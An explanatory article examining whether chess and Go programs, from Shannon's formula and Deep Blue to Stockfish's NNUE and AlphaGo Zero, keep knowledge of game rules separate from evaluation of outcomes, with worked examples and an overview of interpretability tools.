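# Do learned game-playing agents keep knowledge of the world separate from evaluation of outcomes?

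## What it would mean to keep knowledge and evaluation apart

A program that plays a game such as chess or Go needs knowledge of the game (where the pieces stand, which moves the rules allow, what position each move leads to) and a way to judge which positions are good for which player. Early chess programs handled these in separate pieces of code, and a reader of the code could point to each. Today's strongest programs use a trained neural network to judge positions, and a few also learn the rules this way. The parts of a trained network are not labelled by function.

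Researchers want to know whether game-playing networks keep facts about the game separate from judgements of outcomes, and whether they can change one without damaging the other. The answer also matters outside games, because some proposals for redirecting general AI agents assume that an agent's goal is a part that people can find and replace.

### Reward, value and the estimate of value

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, sets out a form that chess, Go and draughts share. A game has a set of positions, each of which includes whose turn it is. Every position $s$ has a set of legal moves, and a function $f(s,a)$ gives the position that follows when a player makes move $a$. These make up *world knowledge*, meaning how things are and what follows from what. The *reward* defines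 the goal. It is zero until the game ends, when it is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for a draw where the game allows one. The code for it can be a few lines that look at a finished game and return the result.

A *policy* is a set of probabilities over the legal moves in each position. The *value* of a position is the result one should expect from it, on average, if both players choose their moves by some given policy. So value depends on who is playing: a slightly better endgame may be a near-certain win between masters and a coin toss between beginners. If both sides play perfectly there is a single optimal value, and it obeys a recursion:

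$$v^*(s) = \begin{cases} \text{the final result} & \text{if the game is over} \\ \max_a \, -v^*(f(s,a)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both lines are written from the viewpoint of the player about to move. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the minus sign converts the new position's value to the opponent into its value to the player who just moved. The best move is therefore the one that leaves the opponent worst off.

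The rules determine the legal moves and the function $f$, and the reward enters only where the game ends. The recursion works backwards from those final rewards, using the rules, to give every position a value. By definition, that value depends on both the rules and the goal, and a value of +1 cannot be divided into a part due to each.

Nobody can run this recursion to the end in games as large as chess and Go. Silver and colleagues estimate about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go, so the number of possible move sequences has about 124 digits in chess and 360 in Go. Programs therefore *search* to a limited depth. They use the rules to try out sequences of moves, and where the search stops, they substitute an estimate for everything that would have followed. Any procedure that supplies this estimate, whether written by hand or learned,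 is an *evaluation function*.

The estimate and the true value can be far apart. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, ran the chess engine Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous endgame study that White wins by starting with a knight check. With a search nominally 30 single moves deep, the move Stockfish ranked first for White scored −2.84 pawns, roughly a 16% chance of winning, and the knight check was not among its top five moves. At depth 39, after 18 minutes, the knight check ranked first at +3.99, roughly 91%. The deeper search changed the estimate but not the true value, since the rules, the goal and the position were the same.

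Better estimates and deeper search lead to more wins. Researchers measure this improvement on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning, and a 230-point gap gives about 79%, whatever the players' ratings.

### One bit of the goal, nine piles of stones

A game small enough to solve by hand shows how much changes when the goal changes. In *Game Theory*, Ferguson begins with a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three chips from a pile of 21, and solves it by working backwards from the end. In the version used here, the players take only one or two stones from a pile of *n*.

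Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move takes everything and wins. With three, either move leaves one or two, and the opponent wins. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. With six, either move leaves four or five, and the opponent wins. The pattern repeats, so the player to move loses at 3, 6 and 9.

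Now suppose that whoever takes the last stone loses. The stones and the legal moves are as before. The only change in Ferguson's labelling method is that the empty pile now counts as won for the player to move, instead of lost. With one stone left, the player must take it and loses. With two or three, the player can win by leaving one. With four, the player must leave two or three, and the opponent wins. Continuing this way, the player to move now loses at 1, 4 and 7.

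| Stones | Value if the last stone wins | Winning move | Value if the last stone loses | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | take 1 | −1 | none |
| 2 | +1 | take 2 | +1 | take 1 |
| 3 | −1 | none | +1 | take 2 |
| 4 | +1 | take 1 | −1 | none |
| 5 | +1 | take 2 | +1 | take 1 |
| 6 | −1 | none | +1 | take 2 |
| 7 | +1 | take 1 | −1 | none |
| 8 | +1 | take 2 | +1 | take 1 |
| 9 | −1 | none | +1 | take 2 |

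Flipping one bit of the goal changes every row. Six of the nine values flip. At 2, 5 and 8 the value stays at +1, but the winning move changes from taking two to taking one.

When winning becomes losing, reversing the signs of the old values does not give the correct new ones. The values at 2, 5 and 8 are wrong, and these errors affect the choice of move from neighbouring piles. From three stones, a player can leave one or two. The sign-reversed table marks both piles as lost for the opponent, but only the pile of one is, so a player who looks one move ahead and trusts the table would have to guess. Sign reversal fails because the recursion takes a maximum, and when the goal flips, both players choose differently at every step.

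A shortcut here is to use the old value at *n* − 1 as the new value at *n*, because avoiding the last stone amounts to trying to take the second-to-last. But finding this shortcut requires understanding the rules, and few games have one so simple. In Nim, where players take any number of stones from one of several piles, Ferguson describes a small adjustment near the end that is enough to play the reversed game perfectly, but warns that the theory of such reversed games is in general much harder. *Advances in Losing*, a paper on these games, makes the same point.

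One also cannot work out the rules from the values, because different rules can produce the same values. If the players may instead take one, two, four or five stones, and taking the last stone still wins, the player to move loses at exactly 3, 6 and 9, as before.

Watching somebody play does not settle much either. A player who leaves one, four or seven stones whenever possible may be trying to avoid the last stone, or may be trying to take it and always counting one stone too few. Wherever there is a winning move to find, the two players make the same one. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point that if you double the probability an agent assigns to some set of possible worlds and halve how much it values outcomes in those worlds, its ranking of actions does not change. The essay presents this as one argument (a weaker one, by its own account)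 that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs and values. The example does not support that conclusion, because a program with its rules in one file and its reward in another would produce equally ambiguous behaviour even though its parts were perfectly separate. The ambiguity is a reason to look inside the agent, or to intervene on it, before deciding either way.

### Three tests

The claim that knowledge and evaluation are separate can mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

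Knowledge and evaluation are *separate by design* if they sit in different components that the builder can replace. *Orthogonality is expensive*, another LessWrong essay, describes the pure case, in which a world model predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function ranks them, and a planner picks the plan with the best predicted consequences. The builder can replace any of the three without changing the others. (The title refers to the essay's main claim, that full separation is inefficient.) If the builder changes one line of a stone-taking program of this kind, the program can rerun the recursion and play the reversed game perfectly.

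Knowledge and evaluation are *separate in representation* if a trained network encodes them in different places or directions. This depends on what the network learned, so a diagram of its architecture is not enough to establish it.

Knowledge and evaluation are *independently changeable* if someone can change the goal while the agent keeps its knowledge and uses it to pursue the new goal, or can change the knowledge while the goal stays the same. An agent that keeps all its facts about the game after its goal is changed, but plays badly under the new goal, does not meet this definition.

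A program can pass the design test without keeping knowledge and evaluation separate in its representations. Consider a stone-taking program that stores the legal moves in one file and a list of nine values in another. The builder can replace either file, but the values depend on the rules. They follow multiples of three because a player takes one or two stones. If players could also take three, the values would be wrong even though nobody had changed their file. AlphaGo was divided in a similar way on a much larger scale. Ordinary code applied the rules of Go during search, and a separate network estimated who would win. That division doesn't show how the value network arranges what it computes about stones and about winning.

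The same stone-taking program shows that a swappable reward is not enough to keep knowledge and evaluation apart. If the builder changes only the line that scores finished games, the program will play the new game correctly when its search reaches the last stone. If the search stops earlier, the program uses the old values and plays the old game. A chess program would have this problem in most searches, because they stop long before the end of the game.

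Storing knowledge and evaluation separately does not guarantee that each can be changed independently. Suppose a network trained on the stone game holds the size of the pile in one group of numbers and the value in another, with no overlap. Reversing the sign of the value numbers gives the sign-reversed table, with its errors at 2, 5 and 8 and its guesswork at 3, 6 and 9. The edit changes the values as intended and leaves the facts intact, but the network has no process for recalculating the values from the rules for the new goal. Learned policies have the same weakness, as *Orthogonality is expensive* points out, because a policy trained for one reward may be very bad for another.

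The tests can also disagree in the other direction. A single network that receives the goal as an extra input, and trains on both versions of the stone game, could switch between them on request without having separate components. It would pass the test of independent change for those two goals, but no one could predict how it would do on a third.

### Networks, and the tools for looking into them

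A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Its input is the game position, encoded as a list of numbers. A *layer* multiplies these by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function (such as setting negative results to zero) and passes a new list to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to bring the final output closer to a target. The lists passed between layers are the network's internal activity, or *activations*, and they vary with the position.

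Many game networks have a shared *trunk* and several small *heads*. The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a smaller version with 39 layers in the trunk and a larger one with 79. A policy head of two layers turns the trunk's output into 362 numbers, one for each point on the board and one for passing. A value head of three layers turns the same output into a single number between −1 and +1. Only the outputs of the heads are labelled, so it takes experiments to find out whether facts about the board and judgements of the outcome are distinct anywhere in the trunk.

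Such experiments often look for a *direction*, which is a fixed weighting of the numbers in a layer. A position's score on that direction is the weighted sum of those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes the main tools and the limits of what each can prove.

A *probe* is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether a knight is under attack. If it succeeds on positions it has not seen, the information is there, but the network may not use it. The fact may be left over from an earlier step and read by no later layer, or the probe may have learned something that is only correlated with the fact. A further problem, which the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also raises, is that a powerful probe may work out the fact itself. This is a serious worry in board games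 because the input contains the whole position, and every fact about the board follows from it. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that will do and comparing it with a probe on a network with random activations and a probe trained on shuffled labels. The researcher subtracts the shuffled-label probe's accuracy from that of the real probe. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

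*Ablation* removes something from the network and checks what gets worse. The researcher can set a component to zero or to its average, or can take out a single direction. If $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ the direction a probe has found, then

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

is the same list with everything along $w$ deleted. If play deteriorates, the deleted information was probably contributing, with the caveat that deletion is seldom clean and may damage other things or leave traces behind. If play does not deteriorate, that is no proof the information was idle, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same move by another route.

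*Activation patching* replaces a component's activations instead of removing them. The researcher runs the network on two positions that differ in one respect, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output shifts. A large shift is direct evidence that the component carries something the output depends on, but it doesn't show what that is or how the network computes it. The researcher must also decide beforehand where to patch. According to Barez and colleagues, even a carefully assembled set of components usually accounts for only 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour under study.

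*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. A common method is to average the activations over one kind of position, subtract the average over another kind, and add some multiple of the difference. If behaviour changes as predicted, the direction influences it. But the added direction may affect several things at once, or act through a path the network does not normally use, and a direction that works on one set of inputs may fail on others.

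All four tools have trouble distinguishing two properties that always coincide, and the stone game is the clearest example. When taking the last stone wins, the player to move loses exactly when the number of stones in the pile is a multiple of three. A probe for divisibility by three is therefore also a probe for the value, with identical accuracy, and a researcher who patches or steers along that direction will see the moves change whichever of the two it represents. No experiment on positions from that game alone can determine which one the network represents. The two are easier to distinguish in chess. An extra queen usually wins, but in some positions the side with the queen is lost, and there a direction that tracks material and a direction that tracks the outcome give different readings.

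## Hand-written engines and the move to learned evaluation

Claude Shannon proposed chess as a test for thinking machines partly because the game sharply defines both the legal moves and the goal. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) outlines a program with code for the legal moves, a search that looks ahead, and a formula that scores the positions where the search stops. Chess programs followed this design for decades. Programmers call those with a hand-written scoring formula classical engines.

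### The parts of a classical engine

The *move generator* takes a position and lists the legal moves. This requires more information than a diagram of the board shows. Shannon's definition of a position also includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move (which may allow a special pawn capture), and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty moves without either make a draw.

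The search plays out moves and replies on an internal board. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black will pick whichever reply is worst for White. The worst results after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move.

Later engines get the same answer with less work by using *alpha-beta search*. Suppose the engine has found that the first move guarantees +1. If the first reply it tries to the second move scores −7, that move is worth at most −7 to White, so the engine can skip the other two replies. The same may happen with the third move. In the best case the engine scores five positions instead of nine, and in a deep search the reduction is far larger. The engine can skip more positions when it tries good moves early.

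A finished game needs no estimate. The engine scores a draw as 0 and a checkmate as a number larger than any evaluation can reach. Some unfinished games need no estimate either, because programmers have worked backwards from the end through every position with up to seven pieces and stored the results in endgame tablebases. According to the *Syzygy tablebases* page of Stockfish's documentation, the seven-piece set takes up about 17 terabytes. Stockfish 16 introduced a display that shows a forced tablebase win as 200 minus the number of single moves needed to reach it. In Stockfish's source code, the last step of the evaluation limits estimates so that they stay outside the range used for tablebase results. The size of a score therefore shows whether the result is proved or estimated.

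The *evaluation function* estimates how good a position is. Stockfish keeps its search, move generator and evaluation in separate files. Classical engines thus separate knowledge of the game's rules from evaluation by design, though the contents of their evaluation functions are less clearly separated.

### Shannon's formula

Shannon offered a formula as an illustration. If $\Delta$ stands for White's number minus Black's, it comes to this:

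$$
\begin{aligned}
f ={}& 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P \\
&- 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line counts kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, and $M$ is the number of legal moves. A positive total favours White. Doubled pawns stand on the same file (column) as another pawn of their colour, and an isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file. A backward pawn has fallen behind its neighbour, and *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2017) defines it as one that cannot advance without being lost.

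Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and pawns on b2, c2 and c3. Black has a king on g8, a knight on f6 and pawns on a7, b7, c7 and d7. No captures are available, so Shannon's formula can be used here. In the middle of an exchange, its score would be meaningless because one side might be a queen ahead for only a single move.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
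| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Doubled pawns | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Backward and isolated pawns | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Legal moves | 20 | 19 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | | +0.1 |

White is a point ahead on material, but its doubled pawns cancel that lead. If the pawn on c3 were on a2 instead, White would have no doubled pawns and three more legal moves, and the score would be +1.4.

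The formula contains facts, such as the number of rooks, and weights that convert those facts into a judgement. The weights also contain knowledge. Doubled pawns are weak because neither can protect the other and the one behind can't advance past the one in front, so over many games a player with doubled pawns wins somewhat less often. The penalty of half a pawn compresses all of this into one number, a prediction about who will win. That number depends on how pawns move and on the aim of the game, but neither appears in it. Shannon wrote that his principles, generalized from many games, had "only a kind of statistical validity", and the 0.5 was his own rough estimate.

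Later work treated the weights as statistics. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* took positions from master events between 1914 and 1933 and proposed calculating the weights from positions whose value was known. Stockfish's developers tested each change by playing games. Nicolet (2016), in *Dev Builds » 20160513-1101*, simplified the doubled-pawn term and compensated by adjusting the table that gives each piece a bonus or penalty for its square. The new version passed a test of 36,094 quick games. Developers could move knowledge about doubled pawns from one part of the formula to another, as long as the total still predicted results about as well.

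The formula also contains the program's goal. Shannon wrote that he had included checkmate "artificially", by giving the king a weight of 200, more than everything else combined. The 200 defines the goal and the 9 for a queen is a prediction about what helps achieve it, but the formula uses both numbers in the same way. If a programmer changed only the 200 to −200, the program would try to get its king captured while still guarding its queen.

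### How Deep Blue's evaluation grew

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, had a much longer formula. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 chess chips, each divided into a move generator, an evaluation function and a search control. The version that lost to Kasparov in 1996 recognised around 6,400 features of a position, and the 1997 version recognised over 8,000. The team added some of the new features in response to specific problems in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They thought the search was already good enough, and spent most of the time between the matches designing, testing and tuning the evaluation.

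The chip first made a fast evaluation in a single clock cycle, based mainly on the value of each piece and the square it stood on. When this was too rough, a slower evaluation scanned the board column by column to assess features such as king safety, pins, trapped pieces and pawn structure.

An earlier prototype, Deep Thought 2, had no way to recognise "bishops of opposite color", an ending in which each side has one bishop and the two travel on squares of different colours. Such endings are often drawn even when one side has extra pawns, because neither bishop can challenge the squares the other controls. This kind of knowledge follows from the rules, but a search might have to look dozens of moves ahead to discover it. The team thought the feature important enough to add in software, although the patch slowed the machine and caused errors where hardware and software met.

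The team could adjust the weight of every feature, but the features themselves were built into the chip. If one was missing, the team had to approximate it with existing features or do without. Setting the weights for 8,000 features was difficult, and the team wrote software tools to help. A team member had already written a tuning program for the original Deep Thought in 1988. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program* describes its basic method as least-squares fitting, which chooses the weights that minimize the squared differences between the formula's scores and a set of target scores. So even in a "hand-written" engine, where people chose the features, some of the weights already came from data.

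Deep Blue also separated search from evaluation less cleanly than the layout of the chip suggests. It searched the first several moves in software, then handed each resulting position to a chip, which searched a few moves further before applying its formula. Campbell and colleagues describe the chip's search as the software's "dynamic evaluation function", so at the software level, evaluating a position included applying the rules of chess.

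### Playing to lose

The losing game, also called antichess or giveaway chess, is a good test of how much of an engine depends on the goal. The first player to run out of pieces wins. Captures are compulsory, since otherwise a player could decline every piece on offer, and the king can be captured like any other piece.

Much of a classical chess engine could be reused for losing chess. The pieces move as before, apart from special cases such as castling. The move generator would need a filter that removes all other moves when a capture is available, and it would no longer have to check whether the king is safe. The line of code that scores a finished game would have to count a player with no pieces left as the winner. Alpha-beta search works on any two-player game of this kind, so it would give correct answers without any changes. Fairy-Stockfish, an offshoot of Stockfish that plays many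 chess variants, also uses alpha-beta search for losing chess.

The evaluation function would have to be replaced. Left unchanged, it would make the engine try to keep its pieces for most of the game. Reversing its sign fails here too, as it did in the stone game. Suppose White has only a rook on a1, Black has a rook on a2 and a queen on h3, and it is White's turn. Shannon's formula gives −9, because Black has an extra queen. Reversed, it gives +9, a huge advantage for White, who has less left to lose. But White must capture the rook on a2. Black then moves the queen to h2, White must capture that too, and Black wins because it has no pieces left.

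A search of three single moves would find this. In many positions, though, the search would stop too early, and the reversed formula would judge them poorly because it counts pieces, while the result depends on who can force whom to capture. Shannon's formula has no term for that. Someone would have to work out which features matter in the losing game and then find new weights for them. The doubled-pawn penalty might become a bonus or be worth nothing. Its old value wouldn't help to settle this, because it was based on games in which both players were trying to win in the usual way.

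Although the files are separate, assumptions from the old goal about what is worth having appear in several of them, not just in the evaluation function. Deep Blue's move generator listed captures first, beginning with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones, because those are often the best moves in ordinary chess and alpha-beta search runs faster when it tries the best moves early. In the losing game, taking a queen with a pawn is often a very bad move. With this ordering, the search would still find the right answer at a given depth, but it would take longer, so it would not search as deeply in a timed game.

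### What a draw is worth

A programmer can make some changes to an engine's goal by adjusting one setting, without touching the move generator or the list of features. *Contempt* is a number in many classical engines that changes what a draw is worth. A draw normally scores 0, but with contempt set to half a pawn, the engine scores it as −0.5 for itself. Suppose the engine can either force a draw by repeating moves or play on in a position that its evaluation function scores at −0.2. It would normally take the draw, but with this contempt setting it plays on, which makes sense against a much weaker opponent.

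Contempt works so easily because the new goal is close to the old one. Pawns, rooks and safe kings help a player who wants to avoid draws about as much as they help one who doesn't mind them. Even so, changing the score of a finished draw only approximates the new goal. An evaluation function that returns a single number gives 0 both to a wild position that each side wins half the time and to a dead one that will certainly end in a draw. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw −0.5, the wild position is still worth 0 but the dead one is worth −0.5. The engine cannot tell them apart until its search reaches the draw. To handle the new goal properly, it would need a separate estimate of how likely a draw is, because that probability can't be recovered from a single score.

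### The switch to a network

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a second way of evaluating positions, an *efficiently updatable neural network*, abbreviated in reverse as NNUE. Programmers first used the technique in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The engine kept its search but used the network to score positions. Later that month the developers made the engine a hybrid that used the network when material was fairly balanced and the classical formula otherwise. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the network had by then added around 100 Elo points, and the hybrid added another 20.

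The network replaced a classical formula that added up many named terms. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces the version for the middle of the game, which includes scores for piece values, piece squares, pawns, mobility, threats, passed pawns, space and king safety, among other things. Experts wrote the terms, and the project's volunteers tuned them by playing test games. According to Stockfish's documentation, the classical evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, a gap that gives the stronger side an expected score of about 81%. The network is stronger even though an engine using it typically examines about half as many positions per second.

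The documentation dates the removal of the classical code to August 2023, but the developers removed it in July. In a note reposted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele (2023)*, they estimate that the code made up roughly 25% of the program. They had kept it for five releases, hoping to find in it new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but they report that this "did not materialize".

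The meaning of a score changed during the same period. In Shannon's formula, +1 means an advantage of one pawn, but since version 15.1, Stockfish has tied +1 to the likelihood of winning.

### Inside the network

The first network received only the positions of the pieces as input. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes this input as two lists of 41,024 yes-or-no entries, one for each player. Nearly all the entries combine the square of that player's own king with the type, colour and square of one other piece, for example "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f6". There are 64 king squares, 10 kinds of other piece and 64 squares for each, which makes 40,960 combinations. The position scored above with Shannon's formula has nine pieces besides the kings, so only nine entries in each list would be "yes".

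Tying every input to the king's square lets the network learn that a knight matters more near a king. By Stockfish 14, developers had revised the scheme to give each side 45,056 inputs, including inputs for the kings, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, then halved the size of the first layer by mirroring the board whenever necessary to keep the king on the right-hand side. Mirroring builds in the fact that left and right are nearly equivalent in chess, so the network doesn't have to learn the same patterns separately for each side.

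The first layer stores a list of weights $W_i$ for each input $i$. For each player it adds up the lists for the inputs that are on:

$$a = b + \sum_{i\ \text{on}} W_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed starting list. If White's rook moves from e1 to e5, only one entry in each player's list switches off and one switches on, so the engine can update the sum without starting again:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - W_{\text{rook e1}} + W_{\text{rook e5}}$$

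A capture requires one more subtraction. A king move changes all the entries in that player's list, so it takes more computation. This updating makes the network fast enough for a search that examines millions of positions per second. The layers after the first are small. The early network produced 256 numbers for each player in its first layer, then passed them through two layers of 32 to a single score. A later version in Stockfish's source code has 3,072 numbers per player, followed by layers of 15 and 32.

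In May 2021 the network gained a direct path from part of its first layer to the output, which Sobczyk (2021) describes in *Dev Builds » 20210518-1606*. This piece-square path gives each input its own number and adds the numbers up, much as Shannon did. Before training, the developers set those numbers to the material values from the classical evaluation, so the network started with part of the hand-written formula. The path mattered most when one side was far ahead on material, where the previous network's scores had been too close to zero.

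The same redesign split the later layers into eight small networks and gave the piece-square path eight sets of numbers, one for each network. The engine picks one of the eight by counting the pieces on the board, subtracting one, dividing by four and rounding down. The example position has eleven pieces, which gives 2, the third bucket when counting from 0. Classical engines often had different weights for the middlegame and the endgame, and these buckets serve a similar purpose. A person chose the boundaries between buckets, and the numbers were learned in training.

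Stockfish can print the two parts of its score separately, labelled "Material" for the piece-square path and "Positional" for the rest. The material figure is an estimate of how much the pieces help rather than a fact about the position, and both parts are trained on the same targets. The material figure also doesn't capture a piece's full value, since the other layers respond to the same piece. To display the value of a knight in a given position, Stockfish's diagnostic code takes the knight off the board, runs the network again and reports the difference.

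### What the network learns from

NNUE learns its weights from other evaluations, whereas Shannon based his on human experience. According to Stockfish's documentation, its network trains on millions of positions, each evaluated by a search of moderate depth. The May 2021 network trained on 64 billion positions that the previous network had generated and scored. The engine searched ahead from each position, and the new network learned to predict the resulting score without searching. Because the search applies the rules, the network's weights come to reflect some of the rules' consequences, which improves its estimates.

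The actual results of games have a smaller part. The training program has a setting called lambda ($\lambda$), which mixes the two sources:

$$\text{target} = \lambda \times (\text{search score, as a chance of winning}) + (1-\lambda) \times (\text{result of the game})$$

For the August 2021 network, Sobczyk used a lambda of 1.0 in the first stage of training, so game results had no effect, and 0.8 in the second. A 2023 recipe, in Next Chess Move's *Update NNUE architecture to SFNNv7 with larger L1 size of 2048*, begins at 1.0 and ends the next two stages at 0.75 and 0.725. The network therefore learns about winning mostly from scores that an earlier evaluation produced.

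More recently, the scores have come from another engine. To train Stockfish 18, the developers could draw on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all of their hundreds of billions of training positions.

This changes what it would take to build an engine for the losing game. Nobody would need to invent features or decide how much doubled pawns matter, and the network's code could stay almost the same. But the billions of training scores and the Leela network that produced them are all for ordinary chess, so the developers would need new games, new scores and some other evaluation to start the process. They would still have to replace the entire contents of the evaluation, but doing so would take computing time instead of expert labour.

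### Attacks come back as inputs

For five years the network's inputs described only where pieces stood, so it had to compute from those positions which pieces attacked which. In November 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (sscg13, 2025) added "threat inputs". Each represents a pair of pieces on particular squares and is active when the first piece attacks the square of the second. The older king-relative inputs remain. According to one post in the forum discussion *Stockfish TI is coming (2025)*, the change reduced the engine's speed by 20 to 25%. The new version still passed its test matches and became part of Stockfish 18.

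The developers have kept adjusting the list of inputs. In February 2026, sscg13 (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, removed the inputs for threats aimed at kings, which saved 13 megabytes. These inputs were unnecessary because an attack on the enemy king is a check, and Stockfish does not evaluate positions in which a king is in check. In April, anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, added inputs for a pawn with another pawn directly in front of it. Stockfish 19 removed more redundant threat inputs and introduced new ones for pairs of pawns. It gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, though that figure covers all the changes in the release.

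The classical evaluation also had terms for threats and for pawns. A programmer wrote the code that detected a threat and chose how many points it was worth. With the new inputs, hand-written code again uses the rules to establish that a knight attacks a rook, but training sets what that is worth in combination with everything else on the board. Facts and judgements are clearly distinct where the inputs enter the network. The first layer then multiplies each fact by weights that were set during training for their effect on the final score.

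The choice of facts also depends on the goal, since developers keep an input if it helps Stockfish win games. An input for pairs of pawns simply describes the board, but it was included because somebody found that it improves play in ordinary chess. A team working on the losing game might well choose different inputs.

### What people still write by hand

Stockfish 19 still has a hand-written move generator and alpha-beta search, with fixed scores for mates and draws. People also choose the network's inputs and the boundaries between its eight buckets. Stockfish's source code from early 2026, shortly before version 19, contains several more hand-written steps between the network's output and the score the search receives. One gives the positional part of the output slightly more weight than the material part. Another reduces the score when the two parts disagree, and a third increases it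 when there are more pieces on the board.

One step adds a quantity called optimism, which resembles contempt. When Stockfish is winning in the current position, optimism is positive wherever the search stops with Stockfish to move (Nicolet, 2022, *Dev Builds » 20221016-0949*). In the early 2026 code, this bonus grows with the amount of material on the board, so an engine that is ahead tends to choose lines that keep more pieces in play. This tendency affects how Stockfish pursues a win without changing the goal of winning, and the developers can adjust it without retraining the network.

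A separate line of hand-written code handles the fifty-move rule. The network does not receive the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, so it gives a position the same score whether that count is zero or about to end the game in a draw. The hand-written line shrinks the score as the count rises, by about a quarter after 25 moves by each player without a capture or pawn move. If the chess authorities extended the limit to 75 moves, a programmer could adjust that line in a minute. If they removed the pawn's initial double step, the programmer could change the move generator almost as quickly, but the network's weights would still reflect games in which pawns had it, and the developers would have to train a new network.

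## One network for choosing moves and predicting results

Stockfish's network scores positions, and hand-written code decides which moves the search examines first. DeepMind's Go programs learned to do both, first with two networks and later with one.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 had separate policy and value networks. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to wins more likely. The value network learned to predict the winners of games that the refined network played against itself. During a search, the policy network narrowed the choice of moves and the value network evaluated the positions reached. AlphaGo also evaluated those positions by playing them out to the end with a fast, crude policy and seeing who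 won.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games and the fast playouts, and merged the two networks into one trunk with two heads. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge one would have to replace to teach the program a different game. Besides the rules, the short list includes the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi under the name AlphaZero. A later system, MuZero, also learns a substitute for the rules.

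Leela Chess Zero still uses the two-headed design. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) rebuilt its trunk so that every layer has a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, but they kept a policy head and a head that predicts the result. The new trunk added more than 100 Elo points, and Leela later beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

### What the network learns to predict

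AlphaGo Zero's training adjusts the weights to reduce a single quantity, called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \pi^{\top} \log p \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $v$ is the value head's prediction and $z$ is the game's result for the player to move, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If the network predicts 0.6 and that player wins, the term is $(1 - 0.6)^2 = 0.16$.

The second term compares the policy head's probabilities, $p$, with a better set, $\pi$, from a search of the same position. If the search puts 80% on one move and 20% on another, a policy that gives each move 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that matches the search has a loss of 0.50. The loss can't go below 0.50 because the search divides its probability between two moves.

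The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, $\theta$, multiplied by a small constant, $c = 0.0001$. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its training games.

The first two terms have equal weight, and both change the trunk. Neither directly rewards representing facts about the board, so training favours such facts in the trunk only where they help to predict the result or the search's choice. The policy head also depends on the goal, because the search favours moves with a higher estimated chance of winning. A different reward would therefore change $\pi$ as well as $z$. Merging the policy and value networks combined two kinds of judgement that already depended on both the rules and the goal.

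Even the game result $z$ depends partly on the network, because AlphaGo Zero saved computation by resigning training games that its search rated as clearly lost. DeepMind played a tenth of the games to the end and used them to keep wrong resignations below 5%.

### Testing separate networks against a shared one

To test the effect of merging the policy and value networks, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games with the same loss. Two had a shared trunk for policy and value, and two had separate trunks. In each pair, one network used AlphaGo's older type of layer and the other used *residual* blocks, which add their result to their input instead of replacing it.

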